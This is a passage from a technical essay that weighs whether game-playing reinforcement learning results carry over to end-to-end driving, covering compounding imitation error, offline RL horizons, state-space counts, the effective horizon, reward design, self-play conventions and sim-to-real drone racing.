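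If the reflex view is roughly right, the case for end-to-end driving doesn't need evidence about long planning. Premise 3 would then be wrong to group driving with Dota 2 on planning, but correcting it would strengthen the conclusion, because a task that needs less planning should be easier if planning is the main difficulty.

The fact that driving is easy for people is weak evidence that it is easy for a network. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that it was far easier to make computers play draughts like an adult than see and move like a one-year-old, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that sight and movement feel effortless because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect them, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. The history of AI supports him, since a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no car could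 drive itself through a city. Driving may take little conscious thought because the brain does much of the work unconsciously, as when a tired driver recognises a child on a bicycle at dusk without effort.

### How errors grow when a network imitates

The length of a task matters in a different way when a network learns from recordings of human drivers. As its small errors carry it away from the situations in the recordings, the errors grow. Researchers call this compounding error, and disagree about how fast the damage grows with the number of decisions, which they also write as H. (In the following, H is the length of the task and not the discount horizon.)

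The classic analysis, by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell in 2010, covers the worst case, in which a network gets every decision wrong after its first error. If the network has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making that first error at each decision, it gets about half a decision wrong on average in a task of 100 decisions, 2 in a task of 200, and nearly 50 in a task of 1,000. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of wrong decisions, because a first error becomes twice as likely and is followed by twice as many others on average. If the network can recover from each error, the number grows only in proportion to the length.

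Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this picture is too gloomy for one common form of behaviour cloning, the technical name for plain imitation learning. They analysed it with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the network more the lower the probability it gave to the action the expert took. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall from the expert's performance is then at most about

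R × log|Π| / n

where R is the largest total reward the task can bring, |Π| is the number of policies the learner has to choose between, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length H doesn't appear. If a trip scores 1 for arriving without a crash and 0 otherwise, R is 1 however long the trip is. If the reward comes at every step, R grows with H, and so does the shortfall, but in proportion and not with the square.

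Foster and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train expert agents on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game Beam Rider, then trained networks to imitate them on tasks of different lengths. The performance gap between the networks and the experts did not grow with task length, and in Beam Rider it shrank slightly.

Several conditions limit what this means for cars. The network must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and it must use the same parameters at every step. Human drivers also vary their actions in the same situation, and with such experts quadratic growth can return when reward comes at every step, unless errors are easy to recover from. Because n counts whole demonstrations, a thousand recorded trips give the same guarantee whether the trips are long or short, but a thousand long trips contain far more hours of driving.

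Steering is also harder to imitate. A network can match an expert's joystick position exactly, but it will always be slightly off when the expert turns a wheel by 3.127 degrees. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If every decision multiplied a deviation by 1.1, a one-millimetre deviation would grow to 12 centimetres after 50 decisions and almost 14 metres after 100.

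The result is surprising because it holds even for stable systems, in which the effect of a small push dies away by itself. The proof uses two such systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner has too few recordings to tell which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but the experts do act, so a learner that imitates them faithfully makes one of the systems unstable, and there its small errors multiply. The argument covers any method that learns only from the expert's recordings, provided the policy it produces is smooth and has at most a fixed amount of randomness.

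This describes the worst case. The walking robot of Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions, but the length of its task did no harm. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain imitation works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. Driving researchers had already found this remedy by experiment. Tampuu and colleagues describe cars with extra cameras pointing left and right, whose images engineers pair with commands to steer back. They also describe projects that added noise to the steering while a person drove, so that the recordings show how a driver corrects a drift. For lane keeping, simulating deviations in the images was enough to stop errors from building up. But adding noise to a real car's steering is dangerous, and nobody can record a recovery from every kind of mistake.

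Another remedy is action chunking, in which the network commits to several actions at a time. On a system that Simchowitz and colleagues designed to be hard, chunks of four or eight actions reduced the growth of errors, although doing nothing still beat every learned policy in the long run. The idea is relevant to cars because some driving networks, such as ChauffeurNet, output a short path rather than a single command.

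Researchers still disagree about why action chunking helps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that policies that decide at every step, but from an older observation, did about as well as chunking. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, which is that chunking shortens the task, so a network that decides once every eight steps has an eighth as many chances to go wrong. In theory, ordinary cloning error can grow as 2^H over H steps, and chunks of k actions still allow exponential growth of (k + 1)^(H/k). Over 24 steps, that is a factor of 17 million for single actions and 729 for chunks of eight.

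Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to an action and compared letting the rest of the action chunk run with having the policy decide afresh. Neither reliably shrank the error, and deciding afresh rarely turned a growing error into a clearly shrinking one. Most of the growth came early, so measurements over a few steps can greatly exaggerate the growth over many steps. For a car, this means that frequent decisions do not guarantee that the policy will correct its own drift.

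### Long tasks and learning from recordings

Car companies have recorded enormous amounts of driving, and offline reinforcement learning could make better use of it than imitation. A program using this method learns which recorded actions led to high reward, without practising. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) found that adding recordings was not enough to solve the long tasks they tested. They collected up to a billion steps, a thousand times the usual amount, for each of four simulated robot tasks. The hardest required a robot arm to move eight cubes to given places. They made the tasks easier to learn in other respects, for instance by supplying exact positions instead of images.

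None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Performance often stopped improving with more data while still well below full success. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, did better on some tasks but did not fully solve them. The same methods could solve versions with fewer cubes, so the recorded data did not cause the failures.

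Park and colleagues blame errors that build up in the value function. As in DQN, the learning target for one situation contains the network's own estimate for the next, so an error in that estimate passes backwards from step to step. They tested this on a puzzle with a row of up to 4,096 positions and two buttons at each. The correct button moves the player forward one position, the wrong one sends the player back to the start, and the player loses a point at every step. As the row grew longer, standard DQN got worse much faster than a version that adds up 64 real rewards before relying on an estimate. Both versions fitted their targets about equally well, but standard DQN's estimates were much further from the true values, and the error grew with the distance from the goal.

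If each use of an estimate adds an error of 0.01 and the errors don't cancel, the total error is about 41 points after 4,096 uses and 0.64 after 64. At the first position, the right button is better than the wrong one by one point, because a mistake there wastes only one step. An error of 41 points can hide that difference.

Adding up more real rewards also helped in the robot tasks, as did splitting the policy into two networks, one that chooses an intermediate goal and another that tries to reach it. Only a method that combined both made real progress on all four tasks, though it did not fully master them.

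OpenAI Five learned with horizons of thousands of decisions, which seems to contradict this, but its training method also mostly relied on about 20 real rewards, or 2.7 seconds, before it used the value function's estimate. It also practised constantly, so whenever the value function overrated a situation, the program reached that situation and the results showed the error. A program that learns only from recordings can't check its estimates like this. OpenAI Five also received rewards for gold and buildings every few seconds, while the robots in Park and colleagues' tasks received a signal only on reaching the goal.

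Driving has an advantage over the robot tasks because a car's route planner already chooses intermediate goals, a job for which Park and colleagues had to add a network. Their result is therefore a concern mainly for what the planner doesn't cover, such as a one-minute delay. At ten decisions a second, a method like standard DQN would use an estimate 600 times over that delay.

Shortening the horizon can also remove information the learner needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) gives small examples in which a learner that receives only short pieces of each recording can't find the best policy, even with unlimited data. In one, a greedy action earns 1 point per step, but using it even once leads to a large loss at the end. If the pieces cover 11 rewards and the final loss is 100, the greedy policy appears to earn 11 points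 but actually loses 89, so the patient policy, which earns 0, is better. In another example, the cut removes the decisive first choice, so good and bad recordings look identical.

The first example applies to a learner that ignores everything after the cut. It doesn't apply to Park and colleagues' methods, which add an estimate of later rewards at the end of each piece, so the loss can still influence the earlier choices. It also applies to a driving program that engineers train or select on eight-second scenarios. Overtaking a slow lorry shortly before an exit gains distance within the eight seconds, but the car misses the exit after they end.

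## State-space size, and what predicts whether learning succeeds

According to premise 3 of the 2020 argument, driving resembles the games in its number of possible states as well as in planning. Researchers have counted or estimated the states of most of the games, by methods that range from exact computation to rough guesses.

### Counting positions in board games

In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares can be empty or hold a nought or a cross, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Only 5,478 of them can occur in a game, as Plaat notes, and only 765 remain if rotations and reflections of a position count as the same.

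In Go, each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 or about 1.7 × 10^172 arrangements. An arrangement is legal only if every connected group of stones of one color has an empty point next to it. On a 2 by 2 board, 57 of the 81 arrangements are legal. The illegal ones are the 16 full boards and 8 boards with three stones in which one stone has enemy stones on both neighboring points. For the 19 by 19 board, early simulations suggested that about 1.2% of arrangements are legal.

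*Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) describes the method that produced the exact number of legal Go positions, about 2.08 × 10^170. The program fills in the board one point at a time and stores only the border of the filled part: the colours of the stones there, which of them still lack an empty neighbour, and how those stones connect. Partly filled boards with the same border can be completed legally in exactly the same ways, so the program counts them together. It then has to track at most about 360 billion kinds of border.

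Nobody knows the exact number of legal chess positions, because it is hard to tell whether a game could ever reach a given position. Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, explains an estimate from 2021. Tromp built a numbered list of 8.7 × 10^45 arrangements that is certain to include every legal position, drew 2 million of them at random and, with other people's help, determined whether a game could reach each one. About 5.5% were legal, which gives 4.8 × 10^44 with a margin of error below 1%. Many texts still give an older figure of 10^47. The choice of list matters. Peter Österlund, whose program did much of the checking, notes in the same discussion that allowing any piece on any square gives about 2 × 10^71 arrangements, and a random sample from those would contain practically no legal positions.

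### StarCraft and Atari

Estimates for video games depend much more on how the game's state is described. The usual figure for the original StarCraft is 10^1685, which *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) takes from an estimate by Ontañón and colleagues. It counts the ways to place 400 units on a map of 128 by 128 tiles (16,384^400) and ignores the units' health and other properties. *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (2018) instead assumes a map of 512 by 512 points and about 10^45 states for each of 100 units. That would give (10^45)^100 = 10^4500 states in total, although the paper prints 100^(10^45). The two estimates for the same game differ by a factor of more than 10^2800.

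The Atari console has 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of working memory, so a game can be in at most 2^1024 states (about 10^308), ignoring the few bits held elsewhere in the machine. The learning program receives the screen instead of the memory. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) puts the number of possible Atari screens at 10^70,000 by counting every combination of pixel colours, but nearly all of those screens are noise that no game could display.

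The limit of 10^308 states is the same for every game that uses only the console's own memory. DQN scored more than five times as much as a human expert at Breakout and zero in Montezuma's Revenge, so the limit does not predict which games are hard to learn.

### States, lines of play and choices

The number of possible games is far larger than the number of states because players can reach the same position in many orders, but people often confuse the two. Tromp counted 386,356,909,593 possible games on the 2 by 2 Go board, which has only 57 positions. The Shannon number for chess, 10^120, also refers to lines of play. *An estimation method for game complexity* (2019) describes it as a lower bound on the number of end points in a tree that includes every move to a fixed depth and determines who wins from the opening position.

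Raising the number of choices per decision to the power of the number of decisions gives a rough estimate of the number of lines of play.

| Game | States | Choices per decision | Decisions per game | Lines of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 5 × 10^44 | 35 | 80 | 10^123 |
| Go | 2 × 10^170 | 250 | 150 | 10^360 |
| StarCraft | 10^1685 | 10^50 | 36,000 | 10^1,800,000 |

The StarCraft row uses Ontañón's figures for a player who can give orders to all units at once, 24 times a second for 25 minutes. DeepMind's count of 10^26 for StarCraft II is lower because AlphaStar gives one order at a time to one group of units.

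The three quantities don't have to rise together. *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup as an Evaluation Domain for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) estimates that a single-player dungeon game has at least 10^14,000 states, far more than StarCraft, but at most 1,000 possible actions in any state.

### Why driving has no comparable number

The rules of Go define what a position is, so its positions can be counted. On a road, positions and speeds vary continuously, so anyone who wants to count the states must first choose how to divide the road into cells.

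Suppose 32 vehicles are on a 200-metre stretch of a four-lane road. Dividing the road into two-metre lengths and speed into five bands gives each vehicle 100 × 4 × 5 = 2,000 cells, and the traffic 2,000^32, or about 10^106, arrangements. That is more than chess has but fewer than Go has. Halving each cell's length, width and speed range gives each vehicle 16,000 cells and the traffic about 10^135 arrangements. After two more halvings, with cells 25 centimetres long, there are about 10^192 arrangements, more than Go has.

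Other choices matter as much. If vehicles are interchangeable, the first total falls from 10^106 to about 10^70, and with 150 vehicles, the number that GigaFlow puts in one town, it rises from 10^106 to 10^495. These totals leave out pedestrians, traffic lights, the weather and other drivers' intentions. Driving can have fewer states than Go or more than StarCraft, depending on the description, so the claim that their state spaces are similar in size is true or false only for a given description. Hu gives a figure for Go but no such number for driving to compare it with.

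Measuring positions on a finer grid also enlarges the state space without making driving harder. *AI and Wargaming* points out that moving a pawn by one square can decide a chess game, while moving a unit slightly in StarCraft II usually changes little, and concludes that "formal state space size is not a good measure of game complexity". Traffic is like StarCraft II in this respect, since a driver does the same thing whether the car in front is 40.1 or 40.2 metres away.

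Hu's driving network illustrates how much visual detail a driver can ignore. Each camera image has 600 by 960 pixels in three colours, which allows about 10^4,160,000 different images if each colour has 256 levels. The network compresses what it has seen into 512 numbers and drives from those. Versions that used between about 40,000 and 160,000 numbers drove worse in the CARLA simulator, and Hu suspects they were harder to train.

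### A corridor and a lock

Two invented tasks show that size and difficulty can come apart completely.

The first is a corridor ten steps long, with a reward at the far end. Its walls have 1,000 tiles, each of which turns black or white at random at every step. The corridor has 10 × 2^1000 states, or about 10^302, which is more than Go has, and the solution is to keep walking forward. A random walker soon reaches the reward, and a network only has to learn that the tiles don't matter.

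The second is a lock that opens after 20 correct digits in a row and gives no feedback until then. Its state is how many digits have been entered and whether they are all correct so far, which makes 41 states. But there are 10^20 combinations, and finding the right one takes half that many tries on average, or about 1.6 million years at a million tries a second.

The lock is hard because it hides part of its state. If a light went red after the first wrong digit, a program that tried each digit once would open it within 200 tries. Random guessing would take as long as before because it wouldn't use the light. Difficulty therefore depends on the task's feedback and how the learner explores, as well as on the task's states. DQN explored mostly at random, so getting the key in Montezuma's Revenge was much like getting the last digit of this lock right.

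### Why a network need not visit every state

State counts became important in the theory of reinforcement learning because the simplest methods store a separate value for each state and action in a table. They learn nothing about states they have never visited, so the practice they need grows with the number of states S. If a task always responds to an action in the same way, a method that seeks out untried actions needs at most about S × A × T steps, where A is the number of actions and T the number of decisions in one attempt. For the lock with the red light, that is 41 × 10 × 20 = 8,200 steps. Storing a table is hopeless for the corridor, because the walls almost never look the same twice.

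A network instead learns a function with a limited number of adjustable parts, and each example improves its estimates for many similar states. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compares the guarantees for tables, which contain S, with those for learned functions, which replace S with d, a measure of how flexible the function is. For example, if the estimate is a weighted sum of d features, the learner needs enough examples to find d weights, however many states there are. In the corridor, d is about 1,000.

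AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games of Go contain about a billion positions, so it saw at most one in 10^161 of the legal positions. It could play well only by generalising from the positions it had seen.

These guarantees hold only if the function can represent the right answer and the learner meets situations like those it trained on. The guarantees for deliberate exploration also require the task to have a simple structure, and Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues list no such guarantee that covers neural networks in general.

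### Comparing theory with practice on 155 tasks

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) introduces BRIDGE, a collection of tasks for finding out which properties of a task predict success in practice. It contains 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated video games) and 33 small grid mazes. For each task, a program recorded what every action did in every reachable state. This let the researchers calculate the best possible play exactly, along with the amount of practice each theory predicts. To keep this feasible, they limited the tasks to between 10 and 200 decisions, and the largest have tens of millions of states. All the tasks are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result.

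They then trained PPO and DQN on each task for 5 million steps. PPO found a perfect policy in 95 of the 155 tasks and DQN in 117. The next table compares these results with five theoretical bounds on the amount of practice needed. A rank correlation of 1 means that a bound puts the solved tasks in the right order of difficulty. The last column shows how often the bound correctly predicts whether PPO solves a task.

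| Bound depends on | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Correct predictions, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions and length (worst case) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Number of states, actions and length | 0.26 | 0.31 | 67% |
| How long random play takes to try everything | 0.35 | 0.27 | 72% |
| How far ahead the rewards matter | 0.69 | 0.58 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% |

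The bound that contains the number of states is little better at predicting whether PPO will succeed than always guessing that it will, which is right 61% of the time. Its estimates of how much practice PPO needs are typically within a factor of 20, compared with 31 for the effective horizon, but it hardly shows which tasks are harder. These results don't contradict the bound mathematically, because it describes a learner that explores deliberately, whereas PPO and DQN explore at random.

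### The effective horizon

In 104 of the 155 tasks in BRIDGE, a program can play perfectly by estimating how much reward each action would bring if it played at random from then on, and taking the action with the highest estimate. PPO solved 80 of those 104 tasks, and only 15 of the other 51.

They turned this into an algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), which finds a solution one decision at a time.

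1. From the present situation, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, play at random to the end. Do this m times and average the total reward.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, move on to the next situation and start again.

With A actions and T decisions, GORP uses T² × A^k × m steps. The effective horizon H combines k and m in a single number:

H = k + log_A(m)

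Here m is the smallest number of random games with which GORP finds a perfect policy at least half the time, and k is the value that minimizes H. The total practice is T² × A^H steps. Suppose k = 1 and m = 256 are enough for a task with 4 actions and 100 decisions. Since 256 = 4⁴, H is 1 + 4 = 5, and GORP needs 10,000 × 4⁵, or about 10 million, steps. The worst case for a task of this length is about 10^62 steps.

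In the lock without a light, a random guesser who has the first digit right still has only a 1 in 10^19 chance of opening it, so H is about 20, the full length of the task. If the lock instead reports, after the last digit, how many of the 20 were correct, the average report is 2.9 when the first digit is right and the rest are random, and 1.9 when the first digit is wrong. About 30 tries with each digit are enough to detect the difference, so H falls to about 2.5 and the lock opens after some 6,000 tries, although it still has 10^20 combinations and the reward still comes only at the end. Laidlaw and colleagues prove the general result that a long delay before the reward need not make a task hard, provided that good early choices raise the average reward even when random play follows.

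The same holds in Freeway, a real game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. For the first 50 decisions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, and PPO and DQN each learned to play perfectly in less than 1.5 million steps. The worst case for a task of that length is about 10^25 steps.

A useful measure should also predict the effects of changes to training. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the grid mazes with extra rewards for progress. The number of states, actions and decisions stayed the same, so bounds built only from those numbers predict no change. The effective horizon's predictions correlated modestly with the actual changes, at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The older bound, based on how far ahead rewards matter, did worse for PPO, at 0.20, but better for DQN, at 0.70. The effective horizon also predicted how much PPO gained in 82 tasks when it started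 from a policy trained on human play or on a similar task.

The measure requires a complete list of states, so nobody can calculate it for a full game of StarCraft or for driving. It covers only tasks with a fixed list of actions, and it does not account for generalisation, which is what makes large tasks possible. For full-length Atari games, the only evidence is a comparison of GORP's scores with those of the standard methods. Of the seven games compared, GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two and beat one of them in three more.

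### Tasks with chance in them

A program can solve a deterministic task by memorising one sequence of actions and replaying it, which wouldn't work in traffic. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues therefore made the BRIDGE tasks random by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of the chosen one. GORP then solved only 26 of the 155 tasks.

Their new algorithm, SQIRL, also explores by playing at random, but trains a network to predict the total reward from any state and action. Because the network generalises, SQIRL never has to return to exactly the same state. To look more than one action ahead, it improves the estimates for up to four rounds, each time adding the reward of one step to the highest estimate for the next, as DQN does.

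The definition of the effective horizon also changes, to k + log_A(1/Δ²), where Δ is the smallest difference in estimated reward between the best action and the next best, on a scale where the total reward is at most 1. With ten actions, a difference of 0.1 adds 2 to the horizon and a difference of 0.001 adds 6. Smaller differences lengthen the horizon because the learner needs more examples to tell the actions apart.

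SQIRL solved 69 of the tasks with randomness, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those on which both failed. The amount of practice it needed had a correlation of 0.83 with the amount PPO needed, while the correlation between PPO and DQN was only 0.48. This is good evidence that PPO and DQN succeed for much the same reason as SQIRL, which is that random play already shows which actions are better. But the randomness in these tasks is only a sticky joystick, which is much simpler than other drivers who respond to what the car does.

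### What this means for premise 4

The evidence on size is against premise 4, the assumption that tasks alike in size and planning are equally learnable. Human data made AlphaStar far stronger, and OpenAI's hand-written rewards made Dota 2 much faster to learn, though neither changed the number of states in the game.

The games do support a weaker claim, that a network can master a task without practicing every situation it could face. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go after seeing a vanishingly small share of its positions. The size of the games is therefore a reason to reject the argument that a network could never learn to drive because practice can't cover every situation on the road, but it isn't a reason to expect end-to-end driving to succeed.

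The effective horizon suggests a better question about driving, namely whether a clumsy driver's average results already show which action is better. They probably do when a lorry approaches in the same lane, because even a driver who steers at random afterwards will usually last longer after swerving away than after driving straight on. But when a car must change lanes a minute before its exit, the averages probably won't show which lane is better, because a random driver would crash long before the exit in either one. Rewarding each waypoint, as Sisask and colleagues do, shortens the distance over which the learner needs such evidence. Pretraining on recordings of human drivers would also help, as pretraining on human games did for AlphaStar, because practice would then start from a driver who usually reaches the exit.

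## What games supply that driving and other tasks lack

Premise 4 of the 2020 argument compares tasks only by size and the planning they need. The games also gave researchers an exact and fast simulator, a score fixed by the rules, opponents with the opposite goal, and a final test in the same environment as training. Driving has at best a weaker version of each.

### An exact simulator

OpenAI Five practised for about 45,000 years of game time in ten months. To collect as much driving on real roads in that period, about 54,000 cars would have to drive day and night, and at first they would steer at random. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that such amounts of experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation.

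The experience also had to be recent. Berner and colleagues found that training slowed significantly when the program learned from games played by a version of itself only a few minutes older. Using each piece of experience two or three times instead of once roughly halved the speed of training. Recordings that cars upload overnight would be much too old for this method, although methods with a replay memory, such as DQN, can use older data.

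Some tasks need far less practice. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, a Sony program that races in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. The game runs only in real time, so Sony trained the program on 10 to 20 consoles, each with up to 20 cars. GT Sophy was faster than 95% of human players within a day or two, and its lap times stopped improving after about 45,000 hours, or five years, of driving. It received a reward for progress along the track ten times a second, so it got quick feedback on its driving.

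Engineers can also start a simulator in any situation they choose, whereas they cannot restage a near miss with a child on a real street hundreds of times. A slingshot pass, in which a car closely follows another on a long straight and then pulls out, may be possible only a few times in a race, or never. Wurman and colleagues therefore asked a retired competitive player to pick the decisive situations on each track, and started many practice runs in variations of them. They made some opponents keep to the left, because a program that met cars only on the right would learn to pass on only one side.

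Finally, OpenAI Five trained in Dota 2 itself, so it could not learn anything false about the game from an inaccurate simulator. A driving simulator only approximates tyres, sensors and people. *RoboRacer Arena* (2026) shows how much this can matter, even for a model car alone on a track. It compares two policies that learned in different simulators and then drove the same kind of small physical race car. The policy from the paper's own simulator finished ten laps at each speed setting up to 6 metres a second. The other crashed after nine laps at 3 metres a second, after eight at 4, and after three at 5. The difference is large, though there were only nine runs.

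### A score fixed by the rules

OpenAI's rewards for gold and buildings were educated guesses, but the company could check them by counting how many games the program won. Driving has no comparable measure of success, because a good trip is quick, safe, comfortable and considerate, and people disagree about how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth.

The problem arises even in Gran Turismo, where races have a clear winner. Racing rules forbid unfair contact, but they are vague, and human stewards judge each incident in context. The game detects contact between cars but doesn't determine who was to blame. Wurman and colleagues tried penalties that assigned blame, but stewards and test drivers found the resulting policies much too aggressive. The team eventually penalised GT Sophy for every collision, regardless of fault, and added extra penalties for contact that stewards would probably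 consider unacceptable.

When rewarded only for progress, the program learned to follow the car in front if that car was fast enough, since overtaking risked a crash and following earned nearly as much. The researchers therefore added a bonus for passing. The final reward had eight components, which they weighted by hand, with some changes from track to track.

The choice of score also determines which policy counts as best. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) ran 64,000 simulated races between four small drones. Policies that ignored the other drones had the fastest average lap, at 4.93 seconds, and the most first places, but crashed in most of their races. Policies trained against varied opponents averaged 4.96 seconds and finished far more often. If only first place counts, the policies that ignored other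 drones may be the better choice.

### Opposed interests

Self-play suits chess and Go because they are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, some strategy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time will break even on average against anyone. If self-play finds such a strategy, the program has that guarantee even against opponents it has never met.

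The guarantee disappears when players share interests. For example, two cars meeting on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and crash otherwise. Self-play will settle on one side, but nothing in training favours either. If half of all training runs settle on the left, cars from two randomly chosen runs will crash half the time, even though neither car ever crashed with copies of itself.

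Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. The maximum score is 25. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and colleagues ran a strong self-play method several times from different random starts. The agents scored about 24 with copies of themselves and about 2.5 with agents from the other runs. Each run had produced its own code, in which a hint about red might mean "play your newest card", whatever that card's colour.

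Shuffling the colours for one of the two partners during training stopped codes tied to a particular colour from working. The score when agents from separate runs played together rose to about 15, and the score with human partners rose from about 9 to about 16. Shuffling left and right would not help a car in the same way, because drivers already agree on which side to use. The car has to learn the existing convention, which is one reason some self-play driving projects add human data.

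The board game Diplomacy lies between the two extremes. Seven players compete, but none can do well without cooperating. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version without negotiation, using no human games. Their method reached superhuman level in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, the agent played well among copies of itself, but its style was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. A year later, many of the same researchers kept self-play close to human play, much as DeepMind had done with AlphaStar. The resulting agent ranked first in a 200-game tournament with 62 people.

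Geles and colleagues also found private conventions among racing drones. Four drones that learned together chose racing lines that fitted each other and almost never collided, but when four copies of one of these drones raced, they completed only about 60% of the course on average. Training in a league like AlphaStar's, where each drone practised against past versions and against policies from other training methods, raised this to about 90%. With eight copies of the league-trained policy, twice as many drones as in training, the figure fell to 56%.

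Even rivals on a race track share an interest in not crashing. If GT Sophy had raced only against itself, it could hit a human driver who brakes for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than it would, and receive a penalty. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained it against a mixture of its older versions and the game's slower built-in drivers. They had to choose the mixture carefully, because training only against the built-in drivers made GT Sophy too aggressive, and training against an aggressive opponent made it less competitive.

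### A test in the same world as the training

A chess program plays its matches on the same board and by the same rules as its practice games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a slight change makes a game easier. They changed Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. In their version of Freeway, the cars stand still, so the chicken can walk across, and in their version of Pong, the opposing paddle freezes after it returns the ball.

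Every type of agent tested, including DQN and PPO, scored worse overall on about 30 altered versions of 17 games than on the originals. In a direct comparison with people on 15 games, even IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from pixels, lost more than half its score in 10 of the altered games. About 130 people, none chosen for gaming skill, practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. Their scores rose in 13 of the 15 altered games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze.

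In Pong, the built-in opponent always moves towards the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Agents learn this shortcut and miss the ball when that paddle freezes. Images that highlight the parts of the screen an agent relies on don't reveal the fault, because they mark the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that tracked the ball itself. A driving network could learn in the same way to move off when the car beside it does, and nobody would notice until that car ran a red light.

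The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between agents and people, because the researchers picked games in which most agents did badly and the people had played for about half an hour before they reached the altered version. IMPALA also stayed above expert players on average, despite its losses. Even so, an agent has not learned to cross a road if it does worse when the traffic stops.

Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels did no worse when colours changed, but most still failed when the objects behaved differently. The best of them, which chose actions with small decision trees, lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games.

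### Racing outside the game

Drone racing is the best counterargument, because programs trained by trial and error in a simulator have beaten champions in races with real drones. The drones fly through a series of square gates at up to 100 km/h, and human pilots steer by video from the drone. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, a program that won 15 of 25 races against three champions.

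Swift's policy is a small network trained in 50 minutes on one computer with PPO, the method also used to train OpenAI Five. A separate perception program finds the corners of the gates in the camera images, compares them with a map of the track and combines the result with motion sensor readings. The policy receives 31 numbers, including the drone's position and the corners of the next gate, instead of the images.

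A policy trained only in an idealised simulator would have failed. Kaufmann and colleagues flew the drone for about 50 seconds while an external camera system measured its exact position. They used these measurements to calculate the errors in the simulator's physics and in the drone's own position estimates, added those errors to the simulator and continued training. In simulated tests with realistic errors, three other approaches, including a policy trained on randomly varied physics, could not finish a single lap. Swift could, but it depends on the track looking as it did during training. It also doesn't perceive its opponent, and four of its ten defeats came from collisions with the other drone.

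Later work removed some of these supports. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone that beat three world-champion pilots in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It had one camera and no external tracking at any stage. The researchers varied most properties of the simulated drone by 40 to 50% during training, so that the real drone would probably fall within the range. After crashes and repairs, they flew the drone around the track with a cautious policy and used images from that flight to recalibrate the camera.

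Average lap times in the simulator closely matched the real ones, but its crash rates predicted real crash rates poorly because it did not reproduce the vision system's errors. This is worrying for driving, where crashes matter much more than speed. The drone also finished only third in a race between four autonomous drones, because it could not avoid the others.

Geles and colleagues trained racing drones in a league. In races between one drone and a five-time Swiss champion, the drone always finished, while the champion completed 53% of the course on average, often because he crashed while trying to catch up. But the drones received every racer's position from a motion-capture system around the track.

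*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to race in simulation from 64-by-64-pixel images and the car's own motion. The policy started last of 20 cars and beat the game's built-in drivers by margins similar to or larger than a human champion's. During training, its value function also received the exact positions of the other cars, much as AlphaStar's received information hidden from its policy. Versions trained without those positions usually failed to win, and versions without a memory could not overtake anyone. The policy drove one type of car per track, in fixed weather, and never raced against people.

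| System | Where it raced | What the policy receives | Help beyond practice in a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy | Simulator | Track map and exact positions of nearby cars | Staged situations and mixed opponents |
| Agent of Lee and colleagues | Simulator | Camera image and the car's own motion | Exact positions for the value function during training |
| Swift | Real track | Estimated position and the next gate | 50 seconds of measured flight, separate perception program |
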